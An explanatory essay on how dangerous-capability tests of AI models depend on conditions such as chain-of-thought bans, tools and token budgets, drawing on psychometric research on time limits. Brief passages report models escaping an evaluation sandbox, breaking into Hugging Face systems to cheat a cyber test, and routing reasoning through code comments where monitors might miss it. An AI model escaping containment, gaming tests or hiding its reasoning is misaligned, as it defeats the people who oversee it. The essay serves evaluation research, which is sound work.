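# Latent and scaffolded capability in dangerous capability evaluations

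## Under what conditions can a model's dangerous capabilities be tested?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests. The results inform decisions about how to train a model, whether to release it and how closely to guard it.

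*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of the idea. It distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do harm with those abilities. It listed nine abilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability of a model to copy itself out of its developer's control. It also recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own behaviour goes wrong.

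Testers can't safely let a model cause a catastrophe to see whether it is able to, so they use what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls proxy tasks, on which performance gives strong evidence about the ability that matters. A current example is Zero Energy, a simulated network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which makes sense if the aim is to measure ability, because with the safeguards on, Astra might have looked as weak as Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse forbidden cyber requests, and in the company's own jailbreak tests it refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for Sol.

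A high score on a proxy does not by itself show that a model could cause harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply a centrifuge. This ability is of little use to a novice, though it may help a state laboratory a good deal.

### From a score to a threshold

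An evaluation score leads to action only once someone has decided how to respond to it. A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards or a halt. Company policies usually use the term "capability thresholds", which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined capabilities at which extra safety measures become necessary.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm and sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum a model would need to follow one. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to that level. They also set a lower alert threshold, because a model could otherwise cross the critical level between tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold,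 Google assesses the danger and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and stricter controls on its use. It can also involve moving the alert threshold, if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, on preliminary tests of the forthcoming Astra, it "cannot rule out" that level. The company therefore acted because it could not exclude the ability, without proof that Astra had it. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against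 Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI later released Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) now explicitly ties each test to a particular threshold, with evaluations sorted under headings such as High biological capabilities and Critical cybersecurity capabilities.

Because of how language models produce text, what a model can do is not a single quantity that a tester can compare with a threshold, although all of the above assumes it is.

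### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network made of many layers of arithmetic. In one forward pass, the text so far goes through each layer once, and the network produces a prediction from which the software picks the next token. The software then adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of fifty tokens takes fifty forward passes.

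Within a pass, results move only upward. If a late layer works out something that an early layer could have used, the early layer has already done its work. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They broke the network's arithmetic into elementary operations on at most two numbers each, and looked for the longest chain in which every operation has to wait for the one before. The length of that chain between one readable token and the next is the model's opaque serial depth. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models, they calculated an upper bound of

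11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum text length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only twenty steps to the bound. A longer prompt gives the network far more to do side by side, and almost nothing more to do in sequence.

A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, which can build on it. The reasoning a model writes out before its answer is called its chain of thought (CoT), and the resulting text is the reasoning trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how developers now train "reasoning models" specifically to produce long chains of thought before they act or answer.

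The distinction between silent and written reasoning holds fairly well for standard architectures. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) applied a related measure to openly available models and found that the measure had grown slowly over recent years. Redwood also expects that designs that carry reasoning forward in internal states, with no readable token in between, could raise it substantially. Banning written reasoning would remove much less of such a model's ability to reason.

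A model that outputs text cannot run a program or open a web page by itself, so engineers put it inside a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated turns and instructions. The model outputs a command in an agreed format, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model receives on its next turn. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access as typical tools. Some scaffolds also collect several candidate answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Scaffolding is one method of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Other methods include prompting, more compute and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

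### One small bug, three conditions

The differences are easier to see in a harmless task that resembles a cyber test. A thirty-line program tracks loans at a library where no borrower may hold more than five books. It keeps a count for each person, adding one for a loan after checking the limit and subtracting one for a return. Someone has planted a bug on line 22, which subtracts one when a borrower renews a book, and no other line adds it back. A borrower with five books who renews one is then counted as having four and can borrow a sixth. The test is to find which line is wrong.

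**No chain of thought.** In the no-CoT condition, the model must answer without writing any intermediate reasoning. Testers have to enforce this because current models tend to reason in writing if allowed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a typical method for mathematics problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). He instructed the model to give "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number" and put ten solved examples before each problem. Where the interface allowed it, he also started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the answer had to come next.

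For the library program, the model gets the thirty lines and must answer "22", doing any tracing of loans and renewals inside the network. If it fails, the tester learns that the model could not find the line number with that much internal computation. The same model may still know what a faulty renewal looks like. The tester must also interpret a success carefully, since a random guess would be right one time in thirty. With a yes-or-no question, such as whether the program is correct, a guess would be right half the time, and the tester would need many programs to distinguish ability from guessing.

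This condition tests a single forward pass only when the answer is one token long, though people often describe it that way in general, as in the title of Greenblatt's follow-up, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025). If a model splits "22" into two digits, the answer takes two passes, and the second pass can use the first digit. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog wrote more carefully of the "forward pass(es)" behind the "final answer token(s)". The difference hardly matters for a line number, but it matters if the tester asks for the whole corrected program with no reasoning first. That could take hundreds of passes, and by the time the model reaches line 22 it has twenty-one lines of its own output to build on. It can therefore work step by step while obeying the ban on reasoning. The no-CoT rule restricts what a model may write, but it tightly restricts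 computation only when the answer is very short.

**Written reasoning.** The model may now write before answering, up to its token budget, which is the most tokens it can use on one attempt. It still cannot run anything. It might trace an imaginary borrower through the code. After five loans the count is five, but renewing one lowers the count to four, so the check allows a sixth loan. The model then gives line 22 as its answer.

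If the model fails to find the bug by reading the code, the tester can examine its chain of thought. The model may have followed loans and returns and never considered renewals. Or it may have been on the right path when the budget ran out, in which case the result reflects the budget as much as the model's ability. The chain of thought is useful evidence about where an attempt went wrong, but it is an imperfect record, because training rewards it for leading to good final answers and does not directly supervise its contents. The model might also have caught the bug if it had been able to run the code.

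**Reasoning with tools.** In the last condition, the model works inside a scaffold and can run the program. It can write a short script that makes five loans, one renewal and one more loan, and see that the program allows a sixth book. It can then change line 22 and rerun the script to check that the program now rejects the last loan. It can also succeed without much understanding, by trying random sequences of loans, returns and renewals until one exceeds the limit, then working backwards from that sequence to the bug.

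A failure with tools is the best evidence of the three that the model lacks the ability, but the tester first has to rule out problems with the scaffold. The scaffold may have rejected a command over a misplaced bracket, cut off the output before the relevant line, or stopped after too few turns. AISI's protocol includes checks for egregious failures of this kind. Even after the tester rules them out, the result applies only to that model with that scaffold and budget.

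Successes need the same scrutiny, because a model with tools can score well in ways nobody intended. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This is alarming evidence of capability, but it also means the score no longer measured performance on the intended task.

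### Two meanings of "latent"

The word "latent" has two meanings in this literature. Greenblatt uses it for reasoning that a model does without a chain of thought. AISI uses it for abilities that a model already has but that testers have yet to "unlock" with better prompts, tools or scaffolds. An ability can be latent in one sense and not the other. If a model names line 22 as the location of a bug without writing out any reasoning, and a tester records the result, the ability is latent in Greenblatt's sense but has already been discovered. If the model could find the bug only with a debugger that no tester has provided, the ability is latent in AISI's sense but not in Greenblatt's, because the model can't find the bug by silent reasoning alone.

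From here on, latent capability means what a model can do in the no-CoT condition, and scaffolded capability means what the same model can do with written reasoning, tools and a scaffold.

### One model, several scores

Suppose a tester prepares a hundred programs like the library one and runs the same model on all of them. The model finds 40 of the flaws in the no-CoT condition, 75 with written reasoning and 95 with tools. These figures are invented, but gaps of that size do occur. On Greenblatt's 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 45% with no written reasoning and 90.6% when allowed 12,000 tokens of reasoning. When Greenblatt added a meaningless count from 1 to 300 to the prompt, the model solved 51%, still with no written reasoning.

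If the safety threshold were 60 flaws out of a hundred, the model would be well below it in the no-CoT condition and well above it in the others, even though all of the scores are accurate. Tests for humans have a similar problem, since a test that depends on speed can rank people differently from one that depends only on what they can solve.

For misuse, the highest score seems the most relevant, since an attacker is unlikely to stop the model from thinking or using tools. But that score is only the highest a particular tester managed, and someone with a better scaffold or a bigger budget may get more out of the same model (the elicitation gap). By contrast, someone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch it planning harm needs to know how much it can work out without writing anything down, and for that purpose the 40 is the relevant score. A threshold that gives only a number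 leaves the choice among these scores to whoever runs the test. The threshold also needs a rule that fixes the test condition, and a reason for that rule.

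## What do time and step limits change in a test of people?

The time limit is the test condition that researchers have studied most, and much of that work belongs to psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) traces the field's standard distinction between speed tests and power tests to Harold Gulliksen, who described them as two ideal types in 1950. A pure speed test has an unlimited supply of items easy enough for anyone to get right, so people differ only in pace. The examiner can count the items each person finishes in a fixed time, or time how long each person takes to finish a fixed number. A pure power test has a fixed number of items of varying difficulty and no time limit, and the examiner counts the correct answers.

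Real tests measure both speed and ability, because able people make mistakes on easy items and hard items take time that the examiner can't ignore. Van der Linden therefore treats every test as a hybrid of the two. Most exams and IQ tests clearly are, since they are timed and their questions differ in difficulty.

A time limit can change who scores higher on a test. Suppose a test has 40 problems, ordered from easiest to hardest. Ana takes one minute per problem and can solve only the first 20. Ben takes two minutes per problem and can solve the first 30. With a 20-minute limit, Ana scores 20 and Ben scores 10. With no limit, Ana still scores 20 and Ben scores 30. Ana scores higher under any limit shorter than 40 minutes, and Ben scores higher under any longer limit. An employer with many routine problems and little time would do better to hire Ana, while one with a few hard problems and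 plenty of time would do better to hire Ben.

### How speeded is a test?

Lee Cronbach and Willard Warrington proposed a way to measure this in 1951. In their definition, which Kyllonen and Zu (2016), in *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability*, quote, a test is completely unspeeded if extra time would not alter anyone's standing in the group. Scores may all rise, so long as everybody keeps their place relative to the others. Cronbach and Warrington, in *Time-Limit Tests*, turned the idea into an index. It needs two equivalent forms of a test, A and B, and scores on each form with and without the time limit:

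speededness = 1 − [r(A timed, B untimed) × r(A untimed, B timed)] / [r(A timed, B timed) × r(A untimed, B untimed)]

Each r is a correlation between two sets of scores. The top of the fraction shows how well timed scores match untimed ones, and the bottom allows for measurement error by showing how well the two forms match under the same conditions. If the limit doesn't change anyone's relative standing, the fraction is 1 and the index is 0. The index rises to 1 if timed and untimed scores are uncorrelated.

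Wilhelm and Schulze (2002) gave people verbal, numerical and figural reasoning tasks under a tight time limit and under one two and a half times as long. According to Kyllonen and Zu, scores in the two conditions correlated at .64, or .93 after correction for measurement error. The index is one minus the square of the corrected correlation, or about .14, which is low because the tight limit barely changed the order of the test takers. But people solved far fewer problems under the tight limit, and the average score fell by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread; about two-thirds of people score within one of the average.)

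Few examiners can test everyone twice, so many judge the effect of a time limit by how far people get. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the GRE graduate admissions test, has treated a test form as unspeeded if every test taker got through at least three-quarters of the questions and at least 80% reached the end.

This rule can miss substantial effects of a time limit, as Gonthier (2023) found in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* He gave 295 French undergraduates 18 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the missing piece of a three-by-three grid of figures. He randomly assigned them to no time limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. Students without a limit took 12 minutes on average, and nearly all of them finished within 20. Students in the 20-minute group failed to reach only four items in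 total, and one student accounted for three of those. The ETS rule would call this test unspeeded, but the group's accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower than that of the group without a limit.

Students with 20 minutes hurried unnecessarily. They were already working faster on the first problem, and they finished with about half of their time left. The time limit did more than cut people off early, because students under a limit were less accurate even when they spent as long on a problem as students without a limit. They were also less confident, and under the 10-minute limit they were less likely to work out the missing piece before looking at the options. Gonthier suspects that the on-screen countdown made people anxious, though he did not measure anxiety.

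Cintron (2021), in *Methods for Measuring Speededness*, defines speededness broadly as the extent to which a time limit alters performance. A time limit can leave questions unanswered, but it can also lead people to guess at random or rush their work, which a count of unreached items does not detect.

### Separating speed from ability

Computers can record how long a person takes on each answer, but that time alone doesn't measure the person's speed, because some questions require more work than others. In an example from van der Linden, one person adds 375 and 229 in nine seconds, and another takes 13 seconds to add those numbers plus 58 and 79. The second person took longer but had more to add, and may well have been working faster.

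His model, which van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, set out in a report that became a journal article in 2007, therefore has one number for the person's speed and another for the amount of work in the item. The basic equation is

E(ln t) = β − τ

where t is the time the person takes, β is the item's time intensity, τ is the person's speed, and E(ln t) is the expected value of the natural logarithm of t. Since subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, the equation says that time equals work divided by speed. Take an item that typically takes 60 seconds for someone of average speed, whose τ is 0. Its β is ln 60, or about 4.09. Someone whose τ is 0.69 works twice as fast and typically takes 30 seconds.

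Nobody takes exactly the same time whenever they face a similar item, so the model treats t as random. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, which gives response times the density

f(t) = α / (t√(2π)) · exp(−½[α(ln t − (β − τ))]²)

The extra parameter α describes how tightly the times cluster. If α is 2 for the 60-second item, about two-thirds of the times for a person of average speed fall between 36 and 99 seconds. An examiner who knows these values can choose a time limit in advance that keeps the chance of running out of time below, say, 5%. *Setting time limits on tests* shows how to do this.

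A separate equation gives the probability of a correct answer:

p = c + (1 − c) · Φ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The value c is the chance of getting the item right by guessing, a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If guessing is impossible and ability equals difficulty, the person has an even chance of getting the item right.

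The model's first equation leaves out ability and its second leaves out time. The model links speed and ability only across the population, where faster people may be more able, less able or neither. It also assumes that each person works at a steady speed throughout. Given a person's speed and ability, the time they take on an item doesn't help predict whether they answer it correctly.

A person who rushes makes more mistakes, but faster people can still be more accurate than slower people. Van der Linden describes a computerised test that gave harder questions to people who were doing well. Abler people spent more time on the test, although speed and ability were uncorrelated, because harder questions involved more work. The correlation between a question's difficulty and its time intensity was .65. Anyone who looked only at the times would have wrongly concluded that abler people worked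 more slowly.

The trade-off makes it harder to compare people. Each person picks a speed, partly from the instructions and partly from habit, and van der Linden calls the ability they show at that speed their effective ability. Scores rank people by ability only if everyone works at the same speed. Otherwise, they partly reflect how fast each person chose to work. Fitting the model does not solve this, because it estimates a person's ability only at the speed they chose, and can't be used to predict how Ben would have done with twice as long. To learn that, an examiner has to make Ben work at different speeds.

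### How accuracy grows with time

The psychologist David Lohman did this with mental rotation problems, in which people compare drawings of figures turned to different angles. He set different deadlines and fitted a curve to each person's results, as Kyllonen and Zu describe. One can write a curve of this kind as

accuracy(t) = L(1 − exp(−r(t − d))) for t above d

and zero before that. The onset d is the time a person needs before they have any chance of a correct answer. The ceiling L is the accuracy they would reach with unlimited time. The rate r sets how quickly they approach it. After 1/r seconds beyond the onset, they are 63% of the way to the ceiling, and each further 1/r seconds closes 63% of the gap that remains. (On a multiple-choice test, accuracy starts from the level of guessing instead of zero.)

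Two hypothetical test-takers, Ana and Ben, illustrate the curve for a single type of problem. Both have an onset of five seconds. Ana has a ceiling of 60% and a rate of 0.10 per second, and Ben has a ceiling of 90% and a rate of 0.03 per second.

| Time allowed | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 38% | 23% |
| 30 seconds | 55% | 47% |
| 40 seconds | 58% | 59% |
| 60 seconds | 60% | 73% |
| 120 seconds | 60% | 87% |

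Ana is well ahead at 15 seconds, and Ben catches up at about 40. After that, extra time helps Ben a lot but barely helps Ana.

Short deadlines alone cannot separate a person's ceiling from their rate. Just after the onset, the formula is roughly L × r × (t − d), so the results depend on the ceiling multiplied by the rate. A person with a high ceiling and a slow rate can therefore score the same as one with a low ceiling and a fast rate. To estimate a ceiling, the examiner needs some deadlines long enough for the curve to flatten.

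The ceiling is close to what many people mean by ability. In 1937 the psychologist Louis Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have an even chance of success given infinite time. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* argues that in practice the curve should level off long before that, so a generous limit is enough. Consistent with this, Lohman found that people of lower ability had lower ceilings, particularly on the more complex rotations, so more time would not have closed the gap. However, he assumed that everyone had the same onset.

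Frank Goldhammer, a German researcher on educational testing, proposed in 2015 that examiners make more use of time limits on individual items. When only the whole test is timed, one person may spend ten minutes on a problem while another gives up after one minute. Giving everybody the same time for each item makes their answers easier to compare. Researchers had tried something similar on a reasoning test for British Army recruits, though the army never adopted the method. They set deadlines of two to five seconds for problems such as "Tom is taller than Fred, Fred is shorter than Mike, who's shortest", and treated a shorter deadline as another way to make an item harder. Audience members at a conference where they presented the work questioned whether a test with such severe deadlines still measured reasoning, or instead measured how well people cope with stress.

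*Can response speed be fixed, and does this lead to unconfounded measurement* (2015), a published reply to Goldhammer's proposal, expressed doubt that examiners could fix the speed at which people work and questioned how fixing it would affect the measurement of ability. A deadline sets only the latest time for an answer, so people can still answer sooner. Gonthier's students hurried through a test they had ample time to finish, which is a good reason to take the objection seriously.

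### Does time pressure change which ability a test measures?

A time limit can change which abilities a test draws on, which is harder to adjust for than a general drop in scores. Kyllonen and Zu review a memory experiment that shows this fairly cleanly. People studied pairs of common words, such as "rain" and "house", for between half a second and eight seconds per pair. People with larger vocabularies remembered more pairs. Those with greater verbal speed, measured by a simple word-sorting test, also remembered more, but only when they had half a second per pair.

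For reasoning tests, the effect seems to be smaller. Wilhelm and Schulze also measured how fast people did simple clerical tasks. Speed on these tasks correlated with reasoning scores at .49 under the tight time limit and .34 under the generous one (.65 and .45 after correction for measurement error). Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, describe what appears to be the same study, with 367 participants. Its conclusion was that a timed reasoning score reflects both reasoning and mental speed, so it exaggerates how closely the two are related.

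An older experiment that Borter and colleagues discuss gave half of its participants timed intelligence tests and the other half untimed ones, and measured mental speed by reaction times. The correlation between test scores and speed was, if anything, slightly higher for the untimed tests.

Borter and colleagues studied 200 people to see whether time pressure explains the link between speed and reasoning, using statistics in place of a second, untimed test. The participants took a reasoning test with three or four minutes for each part. They also did a reaction-time task in which they pressed a key as soon as a plus sign appeared in a display of one, two or four boxes. The researchers assumed that the effect of time pressure grows towards the end of each part, and used this pattern to separate it from reasoning ability. Better reasoners reacted faster, with a correlation between reasoning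 and reaction time of −.42 before this adjustment and −.32 after it. Speed therefore seems to be related to reasoning even without time pressure.

They then split reaction time into a basic component, common to all versions of the task, and a second component that grew with the number of boxes. Speededness was related only to the basic component (−.29), and reasoning only to the second (−.48). This suggests that a tight limit makes a test partly measure something elementary, such as how quickly a person sees the sign and moves a finger. It may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since they measured speed in different ways. With this method, though, fatigue or learning the rules during the test could look like time pressure.

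Researchers have argued more sharply over working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Chuderski (2013), in *When are fluid intelligence and working memory isomorphic*, tested whether its link with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, depends on the time allowed. His first study had 1,377 participants aged 15 to 46, according to Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*. He combined several tests of each ability to reduce the influence of any single one. When people had half the recommended time for two reasoning tests, working memory and fluid intelligence were statistically indistinguishable. Without time pressure, working memory accounted for only 38% of the variation in reasoning (a correlation of about .62), according to The Creativity Post's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*. In a second study, the share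 was about a third.

The proposed explanation is that people with enough time can break a problem into parts and deal with them in turn. People in a hurry have to hold the whole problem in mind at once, so anyone with limited working memory struggles.

Colom and colleagues (2015) also varied the time available for reasoning problems but did not reproduce the effect, and neither did Gonthier. His 10-minute limit for 18 matrices was half the usual allowance, much like Chuderski's, and it lowered accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations compared with no limit. But working memory predicted accuracy about equally well in all three groups. Without a limit, students with better working memory slowed down on the hardest problems, and this difference mostly disappeared under the 10-minute limit.

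This is limited evidence against Chuderski's claim, because Gonthier could easily have missed a moderate effect. He had just under a hundred students per group, so a correlation of .30 in one group would have to rise to about .53 in another for the difference to be statistically significant. He also used only one reasoning test, and his participants were all university students, who probably vary less than Chuderski's participants did. However, Chuderski's strongest result, that the two abilities become indistinguishable, is so extreme that other researchers should see clear signs of it. The dispute remains open, and the obvious way to resolve it would be a large study that randomly assigned people to several time limits and used several tests of each ability.

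### Who gains from extra time?

Extra time is also the most familiar way to adapt an exam for people with disabilities. Someone who reads slowly because of dyslexia may understand the physics in a physics exam but run out of time reading the questions. The extra time is meant to remove that obstacle without making the physics easier.

Sireci, Scarpati and Li (2005) reviewed experiments on test accommodations such as extra time. They examined the interaction hypothesis, which holds that an accommodation raises the scores of students with disabilities and leaves other students' scores unchanged. The experiments on extra time did not support this hypothesis, since both groups tended to gain. But students with disabilities tended to gain more, a weaker pattern that researchers call a differential boost.

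Suppose extra time raises the average score from 40 to 52 for students with disabilities and from 60 to 64 for the rest. The gains are 12 and 4 points, so the differential boost is 8 points, which suggests that the standard limit was a particular obstacle for students with disabilities. The 4-point gain means that the limit also held back the other students. If only some students get extra time, part of their gain may be an advantage over students who would also have scored higher with more time.

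One has to check for a ceiling effect before reading much into such a difference. If students without disabilities already get nearly everything right, their scores have little room to rise, so extra time will appear to help students with disabilities more, even if it would have helped both groups equally without the ceiling.

Extra time does not always help. Researchers at ETS gave some students 35 experimental SAT mathematics or verbal questions in 30 minutes and gave others 23 questions in the same time, or about 50% more time per question. They found little or no difference. An experiment that extended the time limit on the GRE found only very small effects. This is probably because the regular limits were already generous, as Kyllonen and Zu point out. Going from 30 to 60 seconds would help Ben a great deal, but going from two minutes to four would hardly help him. A finding that extra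 time makes no difference therefore applies only to the limits compared.

### Attempts, feedback and aids

An examiner can also limit what people do during a test, for example by allowing only one attempt at each question or forbidding calculators. There is much less research on these step limits than on time limits.

Attali and Powers (2010) ran two experiments with open-ended verbal and mathematics questions. The computer told participants immediately whether each answer was right and let them revise wrong ones. Participants corrected many of their mistakes. Their revised scores were higher than scores from a test without feedback, and more reliable, meaning that they distinguished more consistently between stronger and weaker participants. Participants were also less anxious afterwards. A second attempt can evidently separate someone who made a slip from someone who had no idea how to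 solve the problem.

The open-ended format matters because extra attempts reward guessing on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. If the examiner says "wrong" and allows another try, the chance rises to 50%, though the person knows no more about the subject. Extra attempts at open-ended questions are harder to exploit, but their effect is also harder to predict because a person's attempts are not independent. If they were, and each had a 30% chance of success, three attempts would succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). In practice, someone who has never learned to divide fractions will probably fail three times, while someone who misread a number will probably succeed on the second try.

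Calculators raise a different problem, because they change what a question tests. Multiplying 347 by 86 on paper tests arithmetic, but on a calculator it mostly tests typing. A student asked which of two phone contracts is cheaper can do the sums on a calculator, but still has to work out which sums to do. Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995) compared students with and without calculators on a test of mathematical reasoning for the SAT. Calculators raised scores modestly overall, but the effect varied by question. Some became easier, others were unchanged and a few became harder, so a single correction for calculator use would be wrong for many questions.

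None of this gives an equivalent of the speed-accuracy curve with steps in place of seconds. Such a curve is hard to measure because most steps in solving a problem happen in a person's head, where an examiner can't count or limit them. A second attempt also normally comes with feedback and extra time, so it's hard to tell which of the three helped. For example, two more minutes with a first answer might help someone as much as being told it was wrong. A good experiment would vary the three separately.

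### When does a limit make a score invalid?

Whether a limit spoils a test depends on the construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished two ways a test can fail to measure it. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as reading speed in a physics exam. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. A typing test without a time limit would do that, because typing ability includes speed as well as accuracy.

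A time limit can improve one test and damage another. A nurse in an emergency ward has to calculate doses correctly and quickly, so a tight limit belongs in a test of that skill, but not in a test of whether someone can design a drug trial. Whether to allow aids also depends on the skill being tested. Banning calculators makes sense in a test of mental arithmetic, but not in a test for accountants, who use them at work.

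A moderate time limit sometimes makes a test a better predictor than a very tight or very generous one. Myers (1952), in *The Factorial Composition and Validity of Differently Speeded Tests*, compared versions of a figure-classification test by how well they predicted grades at the US Naval Academy. The best version had a limit that let about 70% of candidates finish. Scores on the speeded tests reflected two unrelated factors, ability and speed, and ability was the better predictor of grades. The grades may have depended partly on timed exams, in which case some time pressure in the test would help to predict them, so 70% isn't necessarily a good target for other tests.

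To set a pass mark, a panel of experts commonly imagines a candidate who is just good enough and estimates how many questions that person would get right. The estimate assumes a particular time limit, number of attempts and set of aids. If any of these change, the same candidate will get a different number right, and the old mark will no longer separate candidates who are good enough from those who aren't.

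Wilhelm and Schulze's results suggest how large the error can be. Suppose examiners set a pass mark one standard deviation below the average under the generous limit, so that about 84% of people pass, and then keep that mark under the tight limit. Even the smaller of the reported drops, 1.5 standard deviations, would cut the pass rate to about 31% if the spread of scores stayed the same. The corrected correlation between the two sets of scores was .93, which is high enough for picking the top ten candidates but doesn't justify keeping the same pass mark.

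In that case, the examiners could set a new pass mark for the tight limit and pass mostly the same people as before. This would not work for Ana and Ben. Ana scores 20 on both the 20-minute test and the untimed one, while Ben scores 10 on the first and 30 on the second. No sensible conversion between the tests would reverse their order, so the examiners would have to decide which of the two abilities they wanted and test for it directly.

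## How much can a model do without writing out its reasoning?

Researchers mostly use mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning. These problems range widely in difficulty, and the answer is usually a single number, which leaves the model almost no room to reason while giving it. Cyber tasks are less suitable because a working attack may take hundreds of tokens to write, which gives the model room to reason as it writes. The published figures therefore mostly describe performance in mathematics, and the same model may be better or worse at finding a flaw in a program without writing out its reasoning.

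### How the ban on reasoning can fail

Testers usually turn off a model's reasoning mode and ask for only the answer, but this doesn't always stop the model from writing out its reasoning. In his tests, Greenblatt formatted the ten solved examples as earlier turns of the conversation, in which the model appeared to have replied with only a number. Where he could not start the model's reply himself, he ended his own message with "Answer:", which leaves a model freer to begin with an explanation than starting its reply would.

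A test overestimates what a model can do without written reasoning if the model writes its reasoning somewhere else. Greg Burnham noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with its thinking mode off as with it on. The model had a Python tool, and it repeatedly wrote code with long comments that printed something simple, so the comments served as a chain of thought. Judged by its scores alone, Opus 4.5 would have seemed to need almost no written reasoning. The answer itself can also contain reasoning. A model that replies "12 × 15 + 7 = 187" has written down a step, even if nobody asked for one. To guard against both problems, testers can take away the tools, cap replies at a few tokens and check what the model wrote.

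Memorised answers also inflate scores. Greenblatt first considered well-known problem sets, including past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of these problems right, and it did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that works out its answers should fail more often as problems get harder, so he took this as strong evidence that the model had seen the answers in training. He then assembled a new set.

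A test can underestimate a reasoning model that has to answer at once, because the model may do badly partly from unfamiliarity with the format. The solved examples are meant to reduce this problem. A tester can also check for it by including questions far below the model's level. If a model that can do algebra gets 7 × 8 wrong, the format is probably the cause. Fine-tuning the model to answer immediately would be a more thorough remedy, but it takes more work and changes the model being tested.

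Testers also need a policy for replies that break the rule. Suppose a model could silently solve half of the problems but explains itself on a random tenth of them. If the tester marks those replies wrong, the score falls from 50% to 45%. Discarding them is fairer in this example, but it would inflate the score if the model tended to explain itself on the hardest problems.

### From scores to a time horizon

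A percentage score depends on the mix of problems, so 45% on one set isn't comparable to 45% on another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by describing each task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The calculation starts from the odds of success, P/(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model succeeds. An 80% chance means odds of 4, and a 20% chance means odds of 1/4. Let t be the time a task takes a person. The method assumes that whenever t doubles, the odds fall by the same factor, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from one hour to two. The logarithm of the odds is then a straight line in the logarithm of time:

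log[P/(1 − P)] = a − b log t

The slope b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which P is one half. The odds there are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so a = b log h. Putting this into the equation and solving for P gives

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

with natural logarithms throughout. The same formula is easier to use by hand in the form: odds = (h/t)^b.

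Suppose a model solves 80% of problems that take a person one minute and 20% of those that take 16 minutes. The odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4 to 1/4, as the time grows by the same factor, so b is 1. The odds at one minute are then h/1 = 4, so the horizon h is four minutes. For an eight-minute problem, the formula gives odds of 4/8, or a one-in-three chance of success.

Another model could have the same horizon and a steeper slope:

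| Human time | Success if b = 1 | Success if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 94% |
| 2 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 33% | 20% |
| 16 minutes | 20% | 6% |

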